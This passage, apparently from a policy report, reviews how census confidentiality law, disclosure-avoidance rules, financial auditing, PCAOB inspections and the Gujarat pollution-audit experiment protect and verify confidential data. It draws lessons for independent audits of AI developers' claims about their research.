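Before the final results come out, the economist must also report on the promised benefits. A technical report, which may contain confidential figures and stay inside the system, records the data and code in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Readers of the published paper cannot see the confidential records, but a second sworn researcher can repeat the analysis on them, so readers don't have to rely indefinitely on one person's account.

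This process is tolerable for a study of ten years of factory employment, but it would be too slow for following AI research, because a developer's pace of research could change substantially before the first researcher got access to the data.

### Answers for statistics only

Two bodies of law protect the records. One is Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which covers the Census Bureau. Section 9 forbids officials from using the information for anything but statistics, publishing anything that identifies a firm or person, or letting anyone outside the sworn staff read individual reports. Wrongful disclosure is punishable by up to five years in prison. Title 13 sets a maximum fine of $5,000, but a general federal law on fines may override it, and the bureau warns researchers of fines of up to $250,000.

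The second law covers statistical agencies across the federal government. The U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (CIPSEA) defines a "nonstatistical purpose" as any administrative, regulatory, law enforcement or other use that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of an identifiable respondent. It also counts disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act as nonstatistical, which stops a competitor from using that act to request a rival's answers. Congress re-enacted CIPSEA in a law signed in January 2019. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Statistical agencies*, sets a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for wilful disclosure. An agency that wants to use some answers for a nonstatistical purpose must tell the public before it collects them.

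Both laws rest on functional separation, which means the government may not use data collected for statistics to regulate, tax or punish the contributor. Firms can still lose from the published results. If statistics show that an industry pollutes heavily, Congress may tighten the rules for every firm in it, but a regulator can't use one firm's answer to build a case against that firm.

A firm has less reason to lie on a census form if its answers can't be used against it. For example, a company that fears an antitrust case would gain nothing by understating its market share on a form that the antitrust authorities will never see.

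Functional separation also lets companies answer faster and more completely. If a form requires the hours worked at each plant and a company records hours only by region, an accountant could estimate the split in ten minutes. But if a regulator might later produce that estimate in court, the company's lawyers would want to check it first and might withhold any figure that the books could not prove. In a letter printed in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962), Secretary of Commerce Luther Hodges wrote that companies often had to regroup their accounts, estimate or send preliminary figures, and that the system worked because junior staff could answer without clearance from auditors or lawyers.

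Protecting a firm's data removes one reason to refuse, but a busy firm still has little reason to take part. Congress therefore made it compulsory to answer the economic census, the bureau's main survey of businesses. Under Title 13, a company can be fined up to $500 for refusing and up to $10,000 for a wilfully false answer. These fines are small for a large company, so the bureau still depends heavily on goodwill.

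### St. Regis and the file copies

In 1956 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began asking the St. Regis Paper Company about acquisitions that might have broken antitrust law. Three years later it ordered the company to hand over, among other things, its copies of reports it had sent to the Census Bureau. St. Regis refused. The bureau had promised on the census form that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation", and had told companies to keep a copy.

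In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company six to three. Justice Tom Clark's majority opinion held that section 9 bound only the officials who received the reports and did not make the information itself secret, and that neither a sentence on a form nor a presidential proclamation could extend the statute. Clark also pointed out that the FTC could have ordered St. Regis to supply the same facts from its other records. Justice Hugo Black wrote in dissent that no fair reading of the promise would let one arm of the government do what the government had said no arm would do.

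The Census Bureau and the Department of Commerce thought the law protected the copies, but the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division disagreed. Even the Solicitor General, who represented the government before the court, had concluded that the copies should be protected.

Hodges told Congress the following summer that some companies had destroyed their file copies and that responses to surveys had deteriorated. The FTC disputed the need for a new law. It had recently sent well over 100 requests that let companies supply either the information or photocopies of their census reports, and a quick check found no company that had objected to supplying the copies. It suggested the bureau could lend companies their old reports as needed, since a court could not demand a copy that belonged to the bureau.

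Neither side had strong evidence. Hodges gave no response rates, and he ran the department that wanted the law. The companies that complied with the FTC were answering an agency that could investigate them, and many would have had to give it the same facts anyway, so this is weak evidence of how freely they would answer future census forms. The strongest evidence is that companies destroyed their copies, giving up a useful record to keep it from investigators.

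Congress sided with the bureau in a 1962 amendment (Public Law 87-813), which made the copies of their reports that companies keep immune from legal process and barred their use as evidence without the company's consent. The amendment doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the FTC can still demand a company's sales figures directly. A similar law for AI developers could protect what they told a statistical body while still letting a regulator ask for their job logs.

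St. Regis was one of several tests of the promise. Anderson and Seltzer (2005), historians of the census, note that standard accounts of federal statistics generally mention the case but leave out several other important episodes.

### Census data and Japanese Americans in wartime

The most serious breach of trust involved data about people rather than companies. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau prepared tables showing where Japanese Americans lived, in some cities block by block. The army used the tables to plan their removal from the West Coast. The government held about 120,000 people in camps, most of them American citizens.

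The tables did not name anyone, but a table can still help a government harm a whole group even if it passes disclosure review, which checks whether a reader could learn something about an individual. The bureau faced the problem again in 2004, when it was revealed to have given the Department of Homeland Security tables of Arab Americans by postal code. It then began to require senior approval for such requests.

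The Second War Powers Act of 1942 suspended the confidentiality of census records for purposes connected with the war. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer published evidence that in 1943 the Census Bureau had used this power to give the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry around Washington, D.C. The exception lapsed in 1947. In 2000 the bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for the bureau's part in the wartime detentions.

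The 1943 disclosure was legal, so stronger penalties for leaks would not have prevented it. A legislature that promises confidentiality can later withdraw it, even for answers already on file. An AI developer might reasonably fear that a government would do this in an emergency, when it would be most interested in the developer's records.

### What a total can reveal

Before publication, disclosure reviewers check for totals that would reveal a single company's figure, either because few companies contributed or because one dominates the total.

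The simplest safeguard is a minimum count, which prevents the release of any total with too few contributors. The Census Bureau sets minimums for both firms and establishments (individual business locations), because ten factories may all belong to one company.

Counts are not enough when one firm is much bigger than the rest, so the bureau also tests concentration. The p% rule treats a total as unsafe if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. Let *x₁* be the largest contribution, *x₂* the second largest and *R* everything else:

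total = *x₁* + *x₂* + *R*

The second-largest firm knows *x₂* and can subtract it from the total, which leaves *x₁* + *R*. If it takes this as an estimate of *x₁*, the estimate is too high by exactly *R*. The total is therefore unsafe if

*R* < (*p* / 100) × *x₁*

A total fails the p% rule if the contributions of all firms except the two largest add up to less than p% of the largest firm's contribution. The rule considers the second-largest firm because, by subtracting its own figure, it can remove more of the total than any other rival can.

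Here are three invented industries, with *p* set at 10:

| Contributions | Total | Remainder *R* | *R* as a share of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 5, 3 | 168 | 8 | 8% | Unsafe |
| 50, 45, 40, 33 | 168 | 73 | 146% | Safe |
| 900, 40, and 18 small firms with 60 between them | 1,000 | 60 | 6.7% | Unsafe |

The third industry fails even though it has twenty firms. By the same arithmetic, many totals for the few leading AI developers would probably fail too.

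An alternative, the (n,k) rule, treats a total as unsafe if the *n* largest contributors supply more than *k* percent of it. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 90, it gives the same three results. It can be stricter than the p% rule when the two largest firms are about equal. For example, contributions of 48, 47, 3 and 2 fail the (n,k) rule because the top two supply 95% of the total, but they pass the p% rule at 10% because *R* is 10.4% of the largest contribution.

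The handbook defines both rules but notes that some of the bureau's parameters are confidential. In the first industry, a setting of *p* = 5 would allow publication. The second-largest firm could then subtract its own 60 from the total of 168 to learn that its rival's figure, which is actually 100, was at most 108. If it also knew that *p* was 5, it would know that *R* was at least 5% of *x₁*, which would lower the limit to 108 ÷ 1.05, or about 103.

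Withholding an unsafe number may not be enough. If an agency publishes a state's total and the figures for all but one of its regions, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction, so the agency must withhold at least one more region. Similarly, anyone with an average for 50 firms and another for 49 of them can calculate the fiftieth firm's figure. The bureau therefore asks researchers for counts of the groups left over when one sample is subtracted from another, and keeps a cumulative record of each project's releases.

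### The 2026 ban on added noise

Until 2026 the bureau could also alter the figures in its own publications slightly at random, a method called noise infusion. If the bureau raised the figure for the first industry's largest firm from 100 to 110 before adding up the total, its rival's subtraction would give a misleading answer. In an industry with many similar firms, the random changes would mostly cancel out, so the total would stay close to the true figure.

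The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, banned noise infusion for all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must now prefer "coarsening" (rounding, broader categories or ranges) and may suppress a figure only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributed the order to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and trustworthy, and called it a positive shift.

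The order affects business statistics unevenly. The Census Bureau already protected most of its economic indicators by suppression, so those will not change. The bureau will return its Quarterly Financial Report to suppression and is looking to replace the noise in County Business Patterns, a set of local figures on employers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis now prefers coarsening for the company data it collects in surveys. Outside researchers at the data centers may still use other methods if their papers carry the usual disclaimer.

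According to The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026), several scientific societies objected that the order would bring less privacy, less usable data or both. Johnson and Bowen warned in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order would move protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census. The Census Bureau has called those standards insufficient and demonstrated the problem with simulated attacks. Business tables, though, are more likely to lose detail than privacy, because suppression and coarsening can protect a dominant firm if the agency applies them widely enough.

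The order also raises the question of whether the agencies are independent, because a government department chose which methods they may use instead of leaving the choice to their statisticians. Departments are supposed to respect the professional autonomy of their statistical agencies under the Trust Regulation, the Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*. In August 2025 President Trump had dismissed the head of another agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that the statistical agencies have had substantially fewer staff and significant gaps in leadership since early 2025. None of this shows that anyone has leaked a firm's records, but firms have to trust the people who run the system as well as the statutes, and users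 need to believe that politicians do not influence the statistics.

### The five safes

Statisticians at Britain's Office for National Statistics devised a framework in the early 2000s for deciding how much protection confidential data needs. Data services in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere use these "five safes", each of which poses a question:

- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
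- **Safe people:** will the researchers follow the rules, and do they have the skills to do so?
- **Safe settings:** does the place of work prevent copying and unauthorised access?
- **Safe data:** how much could the records themselves reveal about a person or firm?
- **Safe outputs:** could the published results identify anyone?

Each of the five controls can be stricter or looser, and strictness in one can partly make up for looseness in another. When an agency posts a file on the internet, it gives up control over people, projects and settings, so it has to remove most of the detail. If vetted researchers use the file in a locked room instead, the agency can leave the detail in and rely on checking the outputs. For example, a researcher who needs exact compute figures for each training run could see them under strict controls on people and settings, even if the public could see only a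 range.

British law enforces several of these controls directly. The Digital Economy Act 2017 sets up a system for accrediting researchers, research projects and the facilities that process the data, and it makes unlawful disclosure a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. As in the United States, a researcher can lose access for breaking the rules even if no information leaks.

The framework has no sixth question about whether the data are true. A secure room can hold false records as safely as accurate ones.

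### When a report is false

Statistical agencies check what firms send them. The Census Bureau receives tax information from the Internal Revenue Service and uses it to maintain its register of businesses, so a firm stays in the statistics even if it ignores a form. For many of the smallest firms, the bureau uses tax records in place of a census form.

Tax records also help expose errors. Suppose a firm reports 400 workers and a payroll of $2.8 million, or $7,000 per worker, while its payroll tax filings show $28 million. Someone probably dropped a digit, and the bureau's staff can call the firm or correct the figure from the tax record. They can also compare a report with the firm's earlier answers and those of similar firms, and ask about anything implausible.

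The tax service may share returns with the bureau for statistical work, but the bureau may not send census forms to the tax service, even if they look suspicious. Without this rule, firms would fill in each census form as if it were a second tax return.

These checks work best on honest mistakes and on facts that a firm has also reported elsewhere. They would not catch a company that gave the same false payroll to both agencies. Tax returns also don't cover many survey questions, such as how many robots a factory uses, and the bureau does not send inspectors to count them. An auditor could similarly check an AI developer's payroll against its tax filings, but not how the developer divides its computing time between research and customers.

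CIPSEA allows an agency to give law enforcement information for prosecuting false statistical reports, unless another law forbids it. But it does not authorise nonstatistical disclosure of certain data that the Census Bureau collects, so the reach of this exception is unclear. Frequent prosecutions would also have a drawback, because firms would again have lawyers review their estimates.

A sworn researcher who finds that one company's figures are impossible can tell the bureau but cannot warn investors, regulators or the public, because even revealing that the company is in the data would count as a disclosure. The research centers could therefore support a finding about how fast AI research is accelerating across the industry, if enough developers contributed, but could not tell the public whether a particular developer's claim about its own speed was true.

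## Financial auditors and their duty of confidentiality

A financial auditor checks a single company's figures and tells the public whether they are reliable. Every company listed on an American stock exchange must publish yearly accounts together with an outside accounting firm's opinion on them. The company is the data holder, the accounting firm is the intermediary, and the relying parties are shareholders, lenders and anyone else who uses the accounts. Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) dominate the work. Their clients make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

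### From ledgers to an opinion

An auditor checks accounts against agreed standards. American companies follow generally accepted accounting principles, and companies in most other countries follow International Financial Reporting Standards. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for $3 million and counts all of it as revenue in the first year. The auditor doesn't have to debate whether this misleads investors, because the standards require the company to spread the revenue over the three years.

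The work starts with an assessment of where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. A bank balance is hard to get wrong by accident, while an estimate of what a struggling subsidiary is worth is easy to slant. The auditor also considers motives, such as bonuses that depend on a profit target, and the company's own controls, such as whether one employee can both create a supplier and approve its payments. Textbooks combine these factors in a formula:

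audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. If the first two are 80% and 50%, and the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the controls caught no errors, detection risk could be at most 6.25%, and the auditor would have to test more. The percentages are judgements, and many auditors use "high", "medium" and "low" instead.

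An error affects the auditor's opinion only if it is material, which in American law means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Auditors often start from 5% of pre-tax profit, which gives a threshold of $10 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million. In 1999, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, warned against relying on the percentage alone. An error of $2 million can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a bribe. Auditors also plan their tests around a figure below the threshold, because several small errors can add up to a material one.

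No auditor can check every transaction of a large company, so most tests use samples. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor picks individual dollars at random and examines the invoice that each belongs to. A $100,000 invoice is therefore a hundred times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one. If a fraction *p* of the dollars is false and the auditor picks *n* of them:

chance of picking no false dollar = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

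Suppose a company reports $400 million in unpaid invoices, of which $10 million are fake, so *p* is 2.5%. A sample of 120 would miss all the fakes only about 5% of the time. With $5 million of fakes, it would miss them all 22% of the time, and with $20 million, almost never. A modest sample can therefore support a conclusion about a very large set of records, as long as the auditor first decides how big an error would matter.

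The arithmetic assumes that the auditor can recognise a fake invoice, and it covers only what the company recorded. Sampling recorded invoices will not reveal a debt that the company left out, just as material balances did not reveal Iraq's undeclared uranium. To find missing debts, auditors check other records, such as the bills the company paid soon after the year ended.

An auditor's main defence against forgery is the confirmation, which involves asking a company's customers how much they owe it and its banks how much they hold for it. The auditor sends the requests and receives the replies directly, so that the company can't forge them. Confirmations became standard in the United States after 1938, when the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented customers and warehouses full of stock.

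Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia. EY approved its financial statements for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three of those years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about the balances, and had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines, where the money was by then supposed to be, said the documents for these accounts were forged. EY refused to sign the latest financial statements, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. The trustee was technically an outsider, but Wirecard had brought it in. Evidence counts as independent only if the data holder could not have influenced it, and an auditor has to establish this for each document.

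### The opinion and the working papers

The published opinion is short and mostly standard text. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. If there is a problem, the auditor can approve the accounts except for one stated matter, reject them, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. Since 2019, auditors of larger American companies have also described in the opinion which questions required the hardest judgements and how they dealt with them.

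Almost all published opinions on listed companies are clean, because the SEC does not normally accept accounts without a clean opinion. A company whose auditor finds a material error before publication therefore has a strong reason to correct it. Much of an auditor's effect on the accounts comes from these corrections, which readers never see.

Everything else stays in the working papers: the risk assessment, the samples, the banks' replies and notes on arguments with management. The papers belong to the auditor. American rules require firms to keep them for seven years and to make them detailed enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the work could understand what the firm did and why. Readers of the opinion know that an inspector can see this evidence, even though they cannot see it themselves.

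The company may argue with its auditor but has no right to edit the opinion. It can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. To discourage this, the SEC requires a company to announce a change of auditor within four business days and to disclose any serious disagreements over the past two years. The departing auditor writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

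### Confidentiality and its exceptions

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbids its members to disclose a client's confidential information without the client's consent. The international code for accountants has a similar rule and also forbids them to use such information for their own gain, even after the work for the client has ended. Accountants who break these rules can be expelled from their professional body, lose their licence and be sued by the client, and those who trade shares on a client's secrets can go to prison.

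The rule has exceptions. An accountant may comply with a valid subpoena and may show working papers to those who review the firm's work or investigate a complaint about it. A firm that audits companies listed in the United States must also show its papers to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an inspectorate that Congress created in 2002. The board may not publish what it collects, and its reports refer to the audited companies by labels such as "Issuer A".

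For more than a decade, China blocked the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly on the ground that working papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row, and it later shortened the period to two years. More than 100 Chinese companies risked losing access to American investors if China kept refusing. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and inspectors went to Hong Kong that autumn. Iran, by contrast, faced a less certain penalty for keeping nuclear inspectors out and had more to hide or protect.

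Auditors may also have to report a client. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act at a listed company must follow these steps:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act probably took place and how it could affect the accounts.
2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor informs management and makes sure that the audit committee, a group of the company's directors, knows about it.
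3. If the effect is material, senior managers fail to put it right, and the auditor therefore expects to resign or to give something other than a clean opinion, the auditor reports to the whole board of directors.
4. The directors have one business day to notify the SEC and to send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, the auditor must give its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it also resigns.

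This sequence gives the company several chances to deal with the problem before any outsider hears of it, but managers cannot stop the report. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what the report contains. Auditors have seldom reached the last step, perhaps because the earlier steps work, or because auditors avoid conclusions that would require them to continue.

In one of the profession's worst recent leaks, Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, gave colleagues confidential information about the Australian government's planned laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. The Treasury had consulted Collins about the laws, and he had signed confidentiality agreements. His colleagues used the information to win work from companies that the laws would affect. The plans dated from the mid-2010s, but the public learned of the leak only in January 2023, after the regulator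 of tax advisers had given Collins a two-year ban. After the Australian Senate published emails about the leak that May, PwC Australia's chief executive resigned, and the firm agreed to sell its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

The confidentiality agreements failed because the secrets were valuable to the firm's other clients. A body that inspected one AI developer while advising its rivals would face the same temptation, and outsiders might not notice a breach for years.

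### Independence after Enron

Enron, an energy company, hid debts in partnerships it controlled and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from consulting and other services. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

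Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the relationship between listed companies and their auditors in several ways:

- An audit committee of directors who are independent of management hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work.
- The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to others after five years.
- A firm may not sell an audit client most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems. It may still give tax advice if the audit committee approves.
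- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.
- The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies.

These rules separate the auditor from the managers whose figures it checks. But the company still pays the auditor, and partners who lose a large client still suffer for it within their firm. Even when the partner changes after five years, the firm still has an interest in keeping the contract.

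### Inspecting the auditors

The board is a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Fees from public companies and brokerage firms fund it, so audit firms can't threaten to stop paying. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits for their risk and some at random, then read the working papers and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Part I.A of the report on each firm lists the audits that failed this test, and the share of inspected audits that failed is the firm's deficiency rate.

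The latest reports on the six largest firms came out in August 2026. Ho and Flook give the rates, by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB reported an audit deficiency rate of 39% across all the firms it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. A staff report in October 2026 found further improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026). Inspectors still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

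A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an industry body, reports that only one of the 312 audits that the board reviewed at the six firms in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. It also warns that the selected audits may not represent a firm's work as a whole. The low number of corrections is limited reassurance, however, because inspectors review the auditor's evidence without redoing the audit and so may miss an error that the auditor missed.

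The four biggest firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, a drop large enough to raise suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), an essay on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, put the odds that random variation explained the fall at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The calculation can't distinguish between better audits, the selection of easier audits for inspection, and more lenient inspectors.

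EY credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The essay suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board, and it may then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The previous year's reports on the four firms all had the same date. This time the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, which would be consistent with long disputes over two of them. Because the law keeps drafts and challenges secret, the board might be unable to clear up the matter even if it had done nothing wrong. The public has to take the board's reports on trust, much as it does auditors' reports on companies.

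Politics makes that harder. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, under new leadership, then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

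The board continues to operate. In November 2026 it approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). In the plan, the board promises to detect poor audits faster and to direct enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. A new standard for firms' quality controls is due to take effect on 15 December.

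The board had an earlier problem with leaks. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired staff from the board after a run of poor inspection results. Some of the recruits brought or obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG partners had colleagues review and improve the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In early 2017, a KPMG partner who learned of the lists reported them, and the firm told the regulators and dismissed those involved. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

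Advance knowledge made the checks far less useful, as it did when Iran obtained inspection questions from the IAEA. The board learned from its sample about the audits that KPMG had prepared for inspection, but little about the rest. The leak came through job offers. An inspectorate has to recruit people who understand the firms it inspects, and those firms can usually pay them more to come back.

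In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for the AI industry, modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw the accreditation of poor auditors, and the government would approve its standards. The PCAOB's history suggests that such a body would need protection from its political overseers as well as from the firms it inspects. A fixed source of funds would help, as would publishing any findings that an overseer changes or removes.

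### When the client pays

Critics of private auditing object that an auditor who depends on a client's fee tends to approve what the client wants approved. Sarbanes-Oxley reduced this conflict of interest but did not remove it. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of forcing companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, as the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan recount in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors paid by the companies they audit, and they tested one with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

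#### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

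The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
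- **Re-measurement:** engineering colleges returned unannounced to take a random 20% of the readings again, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not where.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found that the auditors' reports had understated pollution. For fine suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

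The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. This was not only because better auditors had joined the scheme. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

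A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was only slightly too high. The size of the average effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think that the extreme readings were genuine.

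#### What carries over to other audits

Gujarat's formal safeguards did not stop auditors from inventing readings. Its three-year limit on auditing the same plant is stricter than the American rule, which requires a new partner but not a new firm. But an auditor that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win another. Rotation is therefore a weak remedy as long as clients choose their own auditors.

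The researchers tested the four parts as a package, with too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment does not show that a central pool of money would be enough on its own. They expected partial versions to work poorly. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody re-measured anything, and a plant that could choose its auditor would still look for a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomize their timing.

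Pollution is also unusually easy to re-measure. A second team can sample the same pipe a few days later and compare the results directly. An auditor's judgement about whether a bank's loans will go bad can't be checked against the outcome until the loans are due. An AI developer's count of the chips in a data center can be checked much like a pollution reading, but its estimate of how much AI contributed to a discovery is closer to the judgement about loans.

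Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas a large multinational company has perhaps four to choose from, and some of those may be unavailable because they sell it consulting. Financial auditors also take a long time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such settings should last longer than a year. Auditors of American listed companies are supervised much more closely than Gujarat's were, which leaves less room for improvement. The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not show whether the colleges and the auditors would eventually have colluded.

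#### The defence of client payment

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that an audit firm has more to lose from a false opinion than from an angry client. One reason is that investors who lose money can sue the auditor. In 1999 Ernst & Young (now EY) agreed to pay $335 million to shareholders of Cendant, whose accounts had contained years of invented income. The other reason is reputation, since an auditor's signature is worth paying for only if investors believe it. In Japan, where investors rarely sued auditors, the firm ChuoAoyama lost about a quarter of its clients after its part in an accounting fraud at the cosmetics maker Kanebo became known. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

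Andersen's collapse is evidence for both sides. It showed how severely an auditor can be punished. But Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the defenders' reasoning the firm should have been willing to lose the client. The Houston partners who ran the audit had much more at stake in the Enron account than the firm as a whole did. Reputation protects investors only if those who want to preserve the firm's name can overrule those who want to keep the client.

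Other payers have interests too. A government that pays for audits can put pressure on the auditor through its budget, as critics fear the SEC has done with the PCAOB. Audit committees are a compromise in which the company pays for the audit but the managers under examination do not control the spending. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, along with standard contract terms that would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

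Liability and reputation also deter bad audits only if errors come to light. False accounts tend to be exposed because a company that has invented its cash eventually cannot pay its bills. A developer that overstated or understated how much AI had sped up its research might never be found out, in which case its auditor would have little to fear from having agreed.

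## Bank examiners stationed inside banks

Government examiners work at the largest American banks all year round, whereas a financial auditor reports on a company once a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators similar permanent access, and wrote that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry". A team from METR started work at Anthropic the next month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), noted that the company again compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who try to spot dangerous risk-taking early.

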